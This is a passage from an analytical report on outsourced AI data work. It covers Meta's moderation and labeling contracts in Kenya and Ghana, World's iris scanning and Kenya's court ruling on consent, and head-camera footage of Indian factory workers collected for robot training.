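Wages explain this timing poorly. If Meta wanted cheaper moderators, it could have moved the work to Accra in January 2023 instead of first giving it to Majorel in Nairobi. Teleperformance says its moderators in Accra earn up to 16 times the minimum wage and live in good company housing. If so, they may cost as much as moderators in Nairobi. Language does not explain the timing much better, because both cities have plenty of English speakers and both offices brought in people from elsewhere in Africa to cover other languages.

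The money at stake in court was also far larger than the wage bill. If all 260 moderators had earned Sama's top rate for 2,000 hours a year, their combined take-home pay would have been about $1.9 million a year. They are claiming $1.6 billion, more than 800 times as much. Courts often award far less than plaintiffs ask for, but even a 1% chance of paying the full sum has an expected cost of $16 million, or about eight years of that pay. Leaving Kenya could prevent new claims, though it could not cancel existing ones, and it moved the work to where an order to keep people in their jobs would be hard to enforce in practice.

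A small office can expose a company to local lawsuits that have nothing to do with labor law, including suits over its conduct in another country. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a case that two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, filed in December 2022. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Tigray. One of the Ethiopians is the son of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor whom a group of men shot dead after Facebook posts attacked him as a Tigrayan. Meta argued that the dispute belonged in a US court. The High Court disagreed, because Facebook had a content review center in Nairobi, with 260 moderators, when the case began.

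The move may have had other causes. Teleperformance's purchase of Majorel may have changed which offices were available. Meta may also have wanted a site where a legal dispute would not interrupt moderation. In that case, the litigation would still be a cause of the move, but it would not follow that Meta had sought a country with weak laws.

It is also not clear that Ghana's law is weaker. Carla Olympio, a Ghanaian lawyer working with Foxglove, said she had no doubt that her country's courts and regulators were ready to protect moderators. The practical difference may have been that no Ghanaian court had yet ruled against Meta and the workers had not formed a union. Jessica Pidoux told Rest of World, in an interview that BHRRC excerpts, that these companies go to African countries such as Kenya, where the government is "a bit fragile". Her description fits the companies' arrival in Kenya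 better than what followed, since Kenya's courts proved willing to rule against Meta, one of the largest companies in the world.

Meta has publicly addressed working conditions, but not why it chose Accra. In TBIJ's *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025), the company says its contracts require counseling and pay above the local industry standard, and that it respects outsourced workers' right to organize. Without an internal document or a date for the decision, the evidence that litigation contributed to it is circumstantial, though stronger than the evidence that wages or language did.

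### Smart-glasses footage and 1,108 layoffs

Sama kept labeling data for Meta after 2023. Some of the material came from Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant that answers questions about what the wearer sees. Meta sold about 7 million pairs in 2025, according to ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses*.

On February 27, 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, working with the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published an investigation based on conversations with more than 30 Sama employees. Annotators in Nairobi said they had watched people use the toilet, undress and have sex, and had seen bank card details. One said of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know." The annotators' job was to label objects in the footage and check whether the assistant had answered questions properly.

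Some wearers probably did not know they had recorded anything. UploadVR, a site that covers headsets and smart glasses, explains that the assistant can capture an image when it wrongly detects the phrase "Hey Meta". Others had left the glasses running, and in one case a man's glasses filmed a woman, apparently his wife, undressing in a bedroom.

Meta said that people review this material to improve the product and that it gets "clear user consent". That consent covers, at most, the person who bought the glasses and accepted the terms, and the woman in the bedroom had not agreed to anything. Even the wearer had limited choice, since users cannot turn off the processing of their data, according to The Decoder, a German technology site.

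The annotators had little choice about it either. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) recounts that some told the newspapers they felt unable to refuse an assignment. The people recorded lacked consent protection and the annotators lacked labor protection, and the two groups were probably on different continents. The glasses had users around the world, some under much stricter privacy law than Kenya's. In this case the recordings moved to Kenya, although data collection did not, and strict law at home did little for the people recorded.

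Meta paused its work with Sama in March while it looked into the claims, and then ended the contract. On April 16 Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people, more than four times as many as lost their jobs in 2023. WeeTracker reported that the notice period was six days. Kenyan law requires severance of at least 15 days' pay for each year worked, so someone who had worked there for two years was entitled to about a month's pay.

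Meta's explanation was that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met them and that Meta had never notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, one of the former moderators suing Meta, believes the company wanted to stop workers from talking about human review of the footage. In a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, he said Meta must mean "standards of secrecy". Meta has not responded to that allegation. Both explanations could be true, because a client's standards can include confidentiality.

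It is uncertain whether the glasses footage was the reason. Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026) notes that neither company had said whether the glasses project was the one that ended. *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta's evasion*, by the labor rights group Equidem, connects the layoffs to years of scrutiny by Kenyan courts and accuses Meta of evading its responsibilities. WeeTracker suggests a more ordinary explanation, that technology companies are automating some of this work and putting pressure on their suppliers.

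It is not publicly known where the work went, or whether people still do it. So the end of the contract is weak evidence that Meta moved the work toward weaker protection. It is better evidence of how outsourcing limits the protection workers already have. Kenyan law regulates Sama as the employer, so an employee can challenge an unfair dismissal. But the jobs depend on Meta's contract. If Meta ends it, Sama can make everyone working on it redundant, provided it follows the procedure and pays the severance.

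Sama also seems to have accepted some outside scrutiny. It invited Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates companies on working conditions, to assess it in 2023, and Fairwork later carried out a follow-up.

Regulators responded quickly to the privacy claims. The UK's data protection authority wrote to Meta soon after the investigation came out, and by March 31 Kenya's data protection commissioner had confirmed an inquiry (HapaKenya, 2026). In the United States, plaintiffs brought a class action over Meta's claim that the glasses were "designed for privacy". Kenya's commissioner took about a month to confirm an inquiry, while the moderators dismissed in 2023 had been waiting three years for a judgment, though opening an inquiry is much easier than deciding a case.

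### Labelers without a large employer

Some data workers in Nairobi never had an employer like Sama. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company. He then went to a second job, where he posed as an AI companion and exchanged sexual messages with people he believed were in the United States. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress and eventually quit.

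Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and against sweeping nondisclosure agreements. Koebler writes that such workers often earn a few dollars a day. Sama employees earned an average of about $301 a month, or around $14 for each of 22 working days, plus benefits. The labelers who most need an organization are among the hardest to organize because they do not share an office or employer.

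Rest of World reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had also begun buying labeling work in Kenya and were recruiting people informally. Workers recruited this way may have no written contract and may not know which company to sue, so work can shift to less protected people without leaving the city. There is no evidence that the lawsuits against Sama and Meta caused this. The Chinese buyers were new customers, and they may have recruited informally only because it was cheap and quick.

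### The court cases in late 2026

None of the Kenyan cases has produced a final judgment on how Meta treated its moderators. The case of the 184 moderators dismissed in 2023 was still awaiting a ruling in April 2026, according to Tech-ish. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes another suit.

| Who is suing | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
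| Daniel Motaung | Working conditions and union rights at Sama | Court kept Meta in the case in February 2023; still open in April 2026 |
| 184 former moderators | Dismissal and working conditions; $1.6 billion claimed | Court postponed its ruling again in February 2026 |
| 30 former moderators | Trauma and exploitation; 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings claimed | Suit filed against Meta and Sama |
| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute | Hateful posts on Facebook during the Tigray war | High Court accepted jurisdiction; hearing on new evidence set for November 12, 2026 |
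| Moderators in Accra | Psychological harm and wrongful dismissal | Lawyers were preparing two suits in April 2025 |
| Plaintiffs in the United States | Privacy claims in the marketing of the smart glasses | Class action filed by March 2026 |

Delay has become more harmful to the moderators. Time (2026) reported in November that Sama was liquidating. A company in liquidation sells what it owns to pay its debts, and people whose claims are still in court may recover little. If Sama cannot pay, the moderators' chances of being paid depend on Meta, which maintains that it never employed them. The rulings on jurisdiction therefore matter more to them than they did in 2023.

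Later that month, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported that the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns on technology and human rights, had called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Its executive director, Mercy Mutemi, is also one of the moderators' lawyers. Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and Gathimba argues that it has effectively taken Meta's side. The country's bills on outsourcing reflect the same conflict between attracting jobs and protecting workers. If Gathimba is right, the threat of losing work is influencing the government as well as workers, as the race-to-the-bottom argument predicts.

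### Kenya and Ghana on the four tests

This case adds most to the evidence on *direction*. Meta moved moderation from Kenya to Ghana after a court had strengthened the workers' position in Kenya, and neither wages nor language explains the timing well. A shift between two low-wage sites like this would count as strong evidence for the claim, and this case comes close. But it is one move involving a few hundred people, and Ghana's courts were untested, which doesn't show that its law was weaker. The end of the labeling contract in 2026 adds little on direction as long as nobody outside Meta can say where the work went.

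Nairobi is a real hub, but the sites in Kenya and Ghana were a small part of Meta's operation. Meta said publicly that more than 15,000 people moderated its content at over 20 sites worldwide, so Sama's 260 moderators were less than 2% of the total. The lawsuits have made Kenya far more prominent than its share of the work would suggest.

The result on *selection* is stronger here than in Venezuela. Sama deliberately recruited from Nairobi's informal settlements, and its moderators also included migrants and refugees. Wabe could not quit and go home to Ethiopia, because he had been imprisoned and tortured there. But Meta also needed people who understood the languages of countries at war, and many of those people had fled. A company could therefore end up with highly vulnerable workers without looking for vulnerability. Sama's poorer recruits probably earned more than they would have elsewhere.

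Low wages, English, schooling and donor money can explain why the work came to Nairobi, even without weak law, but its departure is harder to explain without the courts. A company may choose a country for its wages and leave when workers there begin to enforce their rights. A map of where the work is done at any one time would not show that departure.

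## World's iris scans: payment, consent and the order of countries

While Meta's contractors were hiring moderators in Nairobi, another American company, Tools for Humanity, was paying Kenyans to have their eyes scanned. The scans were for World, an identity project called Worldcoin until 2024, which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, co-founded in 2019. The company gives each person it scans a digital ID for proving online that they are human, and in many countries it has also given them cryptocurrency. People need no English or schooling to have their eyes scanned, so two of the usual explanations for Nairobi's data work do not apply here.

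### What happens to a scan

The scanner, the Orb, is a sphere about the size of a bowling ball. As Torpey explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (2026), it photographs the person's face and irises. Software then turns the iris images into an iris code, a string of letters and numbers that represents their pattern. The system compares this code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier and gives the person a World ID unless it finds a match, which means she has already enrolled and cannot have another.

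For this to work, the system has to keep some form of the code after the person leaves. The Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025), which led the European investigation, found that the Worldcoin Foundation, then responsible for the data, stored the codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. The foundation then switched to a system that splits each code into shares, and said it had erased the old codes. A simplified version would hide the digit 7 by storing a random digit, say 9, in one place and 8 in another, because 9 + 8 ends in 7. Neither digit reveals anything on its own. The companies holding the shares can compare codes without any of them seeing a whole code, and their contracts penalize them for merging shares.

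The company says the Orb sends the photographs to the user's phone in encrypted form and deletes its own copy. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Spain's data regulator, the AEPD, doubted that this gives users full control, because they can reach the data only through the company's app.

The foundation argued that the codes are not biometric data in the legal sense, because it uses them to check that a person is unique, not to identify her. The AEPD provisionally rejected that argument. The dispute matters because European law bans using biometric data to identify people, with a few exceptions. The most likely exception here is explicit consent, which people can withdraw. But someone who withdrew and had her code deleted could enroll again and get a second ID. The foundation told the Bavarian regulator that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system.

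Most of World's scanning today is for checking duplicates, but the early scans were also for training AI models. According to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the company described its first stage in the country as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase". Its consent form asked people to let it train AI models on their iris images and send the images to Germany and other countries. The purposes listed on the form were recognizing irises and people, and training staff; none involved chatbots. At that stage, the people the Orb scanned had much in common with the Venezuelans who sold selfies for face recognition datasets.

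### From a Kenyan field test to American offices

World began scanning Kenyans on May 31, 2021, more than two years before its global launch on July 24, 2023. CIPIT, a research center at Strathmore University in Nairobi, puts enrollment in Kenya at over 350,000 people, while the law firm Michalsons puts it at over 300,000. World reported just over two million sign-ups worldwide at its launch. Kenya has less than 1% of the world's population, so either figure suggests that early sign-ups were heavily concentrated there.

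Americans could also have their eyes scanned in 2023, but Fortune (2023) reported that they got no tokens because US cryptocurrency rules were uncertain. Techweez (2023), covering a Kenyan parliamentary inquiry, wrote that this contrast raised questions about whether the company was exploiting Kenya's weaker laws. It may have been, but the contrast came from financial rules. The company still scanned Americans' eyes and withheld only the payment, so the contrast is poor evidence that it was avoiding American privacy rules.

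Europe fits the claim less well. World scanned people in Spain and Portugal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the world's strictest privacy laws. In Portugal, the number of places with an Orb almost doubled in six months, according to Biometric Update's *Portugal orders Worldcoin to stop collecting iris biometrics for 90 days*. The Portuguese regulator intervened in March 2024, so this growth came after Kenya suspended the project in August 2023. If World had been moving toward weaker protection, it should have shrunk in Portugal.

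Spain had suspended the project earlier that month, as DW reported in *Spain halts Worldcoin crypto project over privacy concerns* (2024). The largest enrollment figures after that come from poorer countries. Nearly two million people had signed up in Colombia by September 2025, according to Biometric Update. The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) reports 1.2 million scans in Thailand. This looks more like the movement critics describe, but the totals do not show when people enrolled or whether World would have gone to these countries anyway.

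| Place | Latest known action by the authorities | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 90-day suspension, March 2024 | Biometric Update |
| Hong Kong | Order to stop scanning, May 2024 | Torpey |
| Indonesia | Suspension, May 2025 | Torpey |
| Colombia | Order to close and delete data, October 2025 | Biometric Update |
| Philippines | Cease-and-desist order, October 2025 | Torpey |
| Brazil | Ban in place by November 2025 | The Record |
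| Thailand | Ban and order to delete data, November 2025 | The Record |
| Kenya | Regulator confirmed deletion of data, January 2026 | High Court of Kenya for the original order |
| Spain | Warning before a planned relaunch, February 2026 | PPC Land |

Some of these orders may no longer apply. The Portuguese suspension was temporary, and heise online's *Data protection violation* describes Colombia's order as a first-instance decision.

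World has meanwhile moved into richer markets. It launched in the United States in 2025, and in October 2026 it began offering businesses a way to check that people on Zoom calls are human. It will put an Orb in a client's office so that employees can enroll there. Its first partners include Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, whose staff are not among the world's least protected people, though employees may not feel free to refuse a scan that their employer arranges.

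In Spain, the company planned to reopen in Barcelona in February 2026 and offer digital subscriptions and other benefits instead of tokens. The AEPD warned that the scanning might still break the law, but did not bar the company from opening. It objected mostly that the company had not justified using biometrics in the first place or explained its legal grounds to users, and changing the reward did not address those objections.

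### Kenya had the law but was slow to use it

Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act requires companies to register before processing personal data, to get valid consent, and to protect data they send abroad. A company planning risky processing, such as scanning irises, must also carry out an impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people and how the company will reduce them.

World scanned Kenyans' irises for more than a year before it gave the regulator an assessment. The regulator discovered the scanning in March 2022 and asked the company for its legal basis. In June the company's lawyers sent an assessment, which the regulator found inadequate. On June 23 the regulator told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it had shown a clear legal basis.

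On September 14, the company's lawyers said in an email that their clients would go ahead. The court later called this "utter defiance", which seems a little harsh, since 83 days had passed since the order. But the regulator had rejected several of the company's legal arguments only nine days before the email. The day after the email, it still issued the company's German branch a registration certificate.

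The company has less of an excuse for 2023. On May 30 the regulator told it to stop collecting sensitive data immediately, but at the end of July it was enrolling Kenyans as part of its global launch. IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals, describes thousands of people lining up outside a Nairobi conference center on August 1. Each could receive tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. That was less than four days' pay for a Sama employee, but more than three weeks' income for someone living on $2.15 a day, the World Bank's extreme poverty line at the time.

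Kenya's government halted the scans on August 2, nine days after the global launch. Spain took more than seven months to act, and Germany's investigation ran from April 2023 to December 2024. Once the project was public, then, Kenya acted at least as quickly as Europe. The delay that mattered came before the launch, when the company tested its system on Kenyans for 26 months.

The gap was mainly in enforcement. The Act already contained the rules on registration, consent and impact assessments that the High Court later applied. The Communications Authority, which was supposed to approve the Orb as a device, told the court that it had not known about the project. Mwanaspoti's *Fragmented regulation is hurting Kenya's digital economy prospects*, an opinion column, argues that Kenya's regulators were fragmented rather than weak, though the distinction made little difference to people in the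 queue on August 1.

Kenyan law also had gaps. There was no framework for digital currencies, and the government had never issued the guidelines on commercial use of personal data that the Act calls for. According to Tech Policy Press, the parliamentary inquiry recommended requiring companies to disclose fully how they will use and store Kenyans' data. Some of the rules implementing the Act were also new. The company applied to register only in August 2022, after the registration rules had taken effect.

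Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026), in *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, describe World's strategy as regulatory entrepreneurship, which means building a business where the law is unsettled and trying to influence how it settles. This describes the strategy better than a search for the weakest law does. They found that World complied minimally with data protection rules, used cryptocurrency to grow fast and lobbied the executive branch. The strategy only partly succeeded, because political and legal opposition eventually closed the project.

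A company following this strategy can enter a country with a good law if it arrives before the authorities have learned to enforce it. But Kenya was a poor choice if World was looking for people who wouldn't object. Kenyans had already challenged their government over a national biometric ID, and a court ruled in 2021 that the state should have done an impact assessment first. The Katiba Institute, which brought that case, was also the lead applicant in the case against World.

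### The judgment of May 5, 2025

The company told the High Court that participation was voluntary and informed, and that nobody had exchanged ordinary money for data. It said it had submitted an impact assessment in June 2022 and updated it in September 2023. Its Kenyan marketing agent, Platinum De Plus, said users could withdraw their consent and delete their data. The police closed their own investigation in 2024 after finding no threat to the public, according to Focus Gaming News.

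Judge Roselyne Aburili ruled against the company on nearly every point. She found that it had scanned people without proper registration, an adequate impact assessment or valid consent, and had sent their data abroad unlawfully. She wrote that the tokens offered as payment could be "an irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who did not know their rights. She saw the tokens as a way to get around the law by "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

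Michalsons takes the judgment to mean that nobody can buy biometric consent. The court's order partly supports this, because it separately bans the use of consent obtained through cryptocurrency. But the consent had other defects that would have made it invalid even without a payment. One signature covered several purposes, so a person could not accept the duplicate check and refuse the AI training. Government investigators found that some staff had installed the app for people and accepted the terms on their behalf. According to the company's website, it paid Orb operators for each person they enrolled, which gave them a reason to hurry. The judgment therefore leaves some doubt about whether consent would be valid if a company paid people but also explained everything properly.

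The court gave the company seven days to delete the data under the regulator's supervision. The regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated January 20, 2026, more than eight months after the judgment and over four and a half years after the first scans (Capital Business, *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data*, 2026). The order covers biometric data but does not mention the models that the company trained on it, and deleting the data does not remove what those models have already learned from it.

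### Does payment undermine a poor person's consent?

Regulators elsewhere have reasoned much as the Kenyan court did. The Philippine regulator concluded that the tokens amounted to "undue influence". Colombia's objected that World had offered money without being open about what it would do with the data. Their case against payment has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent is valid only if a person is free to refuse.
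2. A very poor person can hardly refuse a payment worth weeks of income.
3. The risks of giving away a scan are distant and hard to judge, and nobody can change her irises if someone misuses them.
4. So a poor person who takes the money has not freely accepted the risks, and her consent is invalid.

Almost everyone agrees that consent must be free, but people disagree about what this requires. Refusing an offer of $50 leaves a person no worse off than before, unlike refusing to give in to a threat. The Kenyan applicants argued that losing the tokens was itself a penalty for refusing, but that argument would rule out paying anyone for consent, including the rich.

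The premise about poverty would also invalidate many employment contracts. An office job at Sama paid six times as much each month as a scan, and many applicants must have found it just as hard to turn down, but nobody concludes that their contracts were void. Labor law lets desperate applicants take a job and sets minimum terms for it, such as pay and safety.

The strongest argument against paying for iris scans concerns risk. Someone who takes a bad labeling job discovers the problem within days and can quit, whereas someone who sells a scan may not discover any harm for years, when quitting no longer helps. Payment makes this worse because a person who needs the money has little reason to read the privacy notice first. IAPP noted that the notice in Kenya was in English only.

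Scanning the same Kenyans without paying them would not have solved the problem. The consent form would have been just as vague, and World would have unfairly kept all the benefit. Americans who enrolled in 2023 were in roughly this position. A ban on payment also takes an option away from people because they are poor. Paying less does not help much either, since a payment small enough to refuse easily starts to look like exploitation.

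A more promising approach is to allow payment but regulate what the company does in return. The company could be required to explain each use in a language the person speaks, pay her even if she refuses to let her data train AI, and let her delete the data later without returning the money. The Kenyan court criticized failures on most of these points. But World would struggle to offer deletion, because its system has to keep a record of who has enrolled.

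Some regulators object to the scanning whether or not World pays people for it. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". If that is right, even the consent of a well-informed and well-paid person would not justify it.

### World on the four tests

The evidence partly supports the claim about *level*. Kenya had far more than its share of early enrollments, and Colombia's nearly two million users equal roughly one person in 27. Yet these countries had data protection laws, and their regulators eventually used them. European law was stricter on paper, but the penalties for ignoring it were modest compared with the $135 million worth of tokens World sold in May 2025. The Bavarian regulator threatened the foundation with €50,000 for each main order it disobeyed and €5,000 for each failure to report back. These penalties totaled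 €440,000, though the regulator kept the right to impose larger fines.

World is a weaker example of data collection moving toward the least protected people. It tested its system in Kenya early on, but it grew in Portugal after Kenya had stopped it, and later moved into the United States. The orders in Colombia, the Philippines and Thailand came too late to explain the American launch in 2025, and the public record does not show that an earlier order, such as Hong Kong's in 2024, led World to move its scanning to another country.

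The payment probably affected who enrolled more than the choice of countries did. A flat reward attracts the people who need it most, wherever the company goes. Fifty dollars is a little over three hours' pay for someone earning $15 an hour and weeks of income for someone in extreme poverty, so the company could enroll many poor people without seeking them out. No breakdown of enrollment by income is available to show how strong this effect was. In Portugal, the regulator's main concern was children, because World had no way of checking users' ages.

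World's ID is meant for all of humanity, so World had a reason to enroll people in Kenya regardless of Kenyan law. Slow enforcement had more effect on what World could do after arriving than on whether it came. For example, World was able to run a field test for over a year before it gave the regulator an impact assessment.

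## India: cameras on factory workers' heads

In several Indian textile factories in 2026, workers were told to wear cameras on their heads. The cameras recorded egocentric video, first-person footage that developers use to teach robots manual tasks. The data collectors needed only the management's permission, whereas World had to persuade each person to look into the Orb.

### Why robot developers want footage of hands

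Robots weld and spray-paint well, but they are bad at jobs such as sewing, in which the material keeps changing shape as it is handled. Developers hope robots can learn movement from footage of people working with their hands, much as language models learned to write from the huge amount of text on the internet. But no ready-made store of such footage exists, so someone has to record it.

The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026), an investigation first published by openDemocracy, describes the alternatives. A person can steer a robot by remote control, or do a task with a gripper that mimics a robot's hand. Both methods work but are very expensive to scale up. Simulation is cheaper, but simulated objects don't quite match the weight or softness of real ones.

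A head camera is cheap and can record a worker doing her ordinary job. It shows her hands, the object and the order of the steps from close to her own viewpoint, while a ceiling camera might show mostly her back. In Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers*, Spandan Roy, a roboticist in Hyderabad, explains that developers then note how the objects move and the angles of the hand's joints, and train the robot on that.

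Roy added that robots work better when the footage covers more kinds of tasks and places. Collectors therefore want a few hours each from many people. Egolab.AI, an Indian startup, set a target of 100 million hours from 100 million factory workers, or one hour each.

Demand is far ahead of supply. Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, cites an investment firm's estimate that robotics labs will need between 100 million and 1 billion hours of recordings within two or three years. Awign, which runs a network of Indian gig workers, records over 1,000 hours a day. At 1,000 hours a day, reaching 100 million would take about 270 years. Scroll puts the labs' likely spending at $1.5 billion to $50 billion, which works out to $15 an hour at the low end and $50 at the high end.

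### From a sewing machine to a robotics lab

Two teenagers from Maharashtra founded Egolab in January 2026. In March they sold it to Build AI, an American startup whose founders are about the same age.

At Pearl Global's factory, which makes clothes for Zara and Gap, a team of six to ten young people came every day to hand out the cameras. They wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's ID and collected the cameras in the afternoon. The cameras saved the footage in three-minute clips. Egolab says it then blurs faces, mutes voices and packages the clips for robotics companies. In a company document, it named Tesla, Boston Dynamics and Figure AI among these companies. Neither Scroll nor The India Forum reports a comment from any of the three, so it is unconfirmed that they bought the footage.

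In return for access, Egolab offered factories a free "labour efficiency report" based on the same footage. A sample report rated the best and worst workers and put the cost of idle time at 33,000 rupees a day. It also noted that people had gathered near one camera wearer between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. So when managers told workers that the cameras measured their output, this was partly true.

Build AI also gives footage away. Its *Egocentric-10K* dataset contains 10,000 hours from 85 factories. At an average of 4.68 hours per worker, that is about 2,100 people. Its successor, *Egocentric-100K*, is ten times as large and shows about 14,200 people. The company's descriptions give the resolution and lens settings but include nothing about consent, pay or even the country where the footage was filmed. Both datasets came out in late 2025, before Egolab existed, so they cannot include what Egolab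 recorded at Pearl Global.

The license allows commercial use, and the larger dataset's page showed more than 245,000 downloads in a month. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies if a worker changes her mind. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Egocentric 10K* covers a small extract with eight workers from one factory. It warns against using the footage to monitor workers or compare their performance. Egolab, now part of Build AI, was offering factories this kind of monitoring and comparison.

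### What workers heard, and what they did

The practice became widely known in April 2026, when a video of garment workers wearing the cameras went viral. Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026) reports that local factory owners denied using such cameras or knowing about them.

Scroll identified the site as Pearl Global's unit in Gurugram, near Delhi. Its reporters interviewed workers there and read Egolab's company documents. The workers said that two executives they had never met handed out the devices and told them to wear them for a week, saying the company wanted to know what they did during their shifts. They said nobody asked for their consent, verbally or in writing. They learned about the robots from comments on the viral video.

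openDemocracy interviewed 20 workers, some at Pearl Global and others at Pearl Apparel, a smaller and unrelated company. The explanations varied. Some heard that clients would see the quality of their sewing and place more orders, which would lead to raises. A supervisor told one tailor that the recording was for "training", but not who or what it would train. A human resources manager at Pearl Apparel said senior management had not told the department the purpose either, so the people giving the instructions may not have known that they were misleading anyone.

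The two investigations differ on pay and hours. Scroll's interviewees worked 12-hour shifts for 20,000 to 30,000 rupees a month, while The India Forum describes eight-hour shifts for about 15,100 rupees, rising to 18,500 in April. The investigations share some evidence, because Scroll passed Egolab's sales pitch to openDemocracy. But according to the interviews in both, workers did not know why they were being recorded and received only a carton of mango juice for it.

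Many workers resisted. A young tailor at Pearl Apparel and his friends pried open the cameras, put the memory cards in their phones and found that the devices had recorded their voices as well as their hands. Others switched the cameras off, or took them off to go to the toilet and did not put them back on. Some complained that the batteries heated up near their temples and gave them headaches. When one woman removed her camera, her supervisor repeatedly told her to put it back on. According to a manager at Pearl Apparel, no worker wore the camera for a full eight hours.

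Pearl Global's workers also stopped work twice that April, but over wages. They went back after the company agreed to pay the new minimum wage, and the recording continued for another day or two. The recording ended at both factories after about two weeks. The resistance must have spoiled some of the footage, but it may not be why the recording stopped, since the people Scroll interviewed had been told to expect only a week of it.

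The practice extended beyond Egolab. The *Guardian* published its own investigation on June 24, later summarized by GoodElectronics, a network that campaigns for electronics workers. The investigation found that collectors paid the factories, while workers reported no extra pay. The collectors said factory management had given them permission.

In October, NPR visited a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where three men were handing out GoPros and smart glasses. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who was packing aprons and had been told to wear a camera for the third time. She has worked there for ten years and earns $90 a month. She learned from NPR's reporter what the footage was for. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

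Egolab promised in its documents that workers opt in voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. When Scroll asked about Pearl Global, Egolab's head of business operations said that the company had taken consent "in our own way", and did not explain further. Pearl Global, Pearl Apparel, Egolab and Build AI did not answer openDemocracy's questions.

### Filming housework for 250 rupees an hour

Objectways, a data company, also does much of its business in Karur, where its chief executive, Ravi Shankar, grew up. He now lives in the United States. The company's staff both record and label data. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026) describes workers annotating data for a household robot while a colleague in a test kitchen filmed their own use of robotic pincers.

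Objectways also buys video from people at home. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes or washing dishes. She earns 250 rupees, a little over $2, for an hour of video. "Who else will give you 250 rupees an hour just for doing housework?" she asked AFP in Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Kirubakaran works from about nine to six, six days a week, so her $90 a month comes to about 38 cents an hour, including breaks. Sriramyachandra's rate is more than five times that, but it is per hour of finished video, and the app alerts her when her hands are out of view.

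Kava describes an in-between case, in which Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, recruited shopkeepers and tailors at a Bengaluru market to wear cameras while they worked. It told them the footage would train robots, and several heard that the robots might eventually do their jobs. They started at 300 rupees an hour with nothing in writing, and within days most were getting 200, without warning.

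| Who wore the camera | Told about the robots? | Payment for recording | Room to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailors at Pearl Global and Pearl Apparel | No | Mango juice | Supervisors insisted; many took the cameras off |
| Kirubakaran in Karur | Not by the company | None reported | Told to wear it |
| Market vendors in Bengaluru | Yes | 300 rupees an hour, soon cut to 200 | Could decline, but had no written terms |
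| Sriramyachandra in Chennai | Yes | 250 rupees an hour of video | Films at home and could stop |

The comparison shows that low pay and lack of choice are separate problems. Sriramyachandra may be getting a poor deal, since she receives less than a fifth of the price if buyers pay $15 an hour or more for footage. But she knows what she is selling. Even with a bonus, Kirubakaran would not have known what the camera was for, and she would have found it hard to refuse an instruction at the only job she says she knows how to do.

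Clifton Rosario, a trade union leader, thinks the market vendors were not really free to refuse either, which is close to the Kenyan court's view of World's tokens. He told Kava that India's Supreme Court has recognized poverty as a form of compulsion, and that a vendor who fears eviction and faces rising prices will accept almost anything. His objection to Instawork's terms is fair, and it applies more strongly in the factories, where workers were under a supervisor's orders and received no money for the recording.

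Build AI could apparently have afforded to pay the people recorded in Egocentric-100K, so cost is not a convincing reason for leaving workers unpaid. At 250 rupees an hour, all the footage in the dataset would cost about 25 million rupees, or roughly $260,000, and the company's chief executive says it has raised $22 million. It is not known whether the people recorded received anything.

Collectors can gather data faster through a factory because one agreement with the management gives them access to hundreds of people. Asking each worker takes time, and some will say no. One tailor at Pearl Global said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot.

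The companies that answered reporters defended their business without explaining why an employer should be able to decide on a worker's behalf. Instawork said that people review the rate before accepting work and can ask it to delete their data, but none of the vendors Kava interviewed had heard of a way to do so. Shankar told AFP that robots should take over some jobs so that people can do better things. Manish Agarwal of Humyn Labs, a Bengaluru company that records conversations as well as video, denied that robots will steal jobs and suggested that a welder in India could one day manage a robot in Prague.

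### Hands and the law

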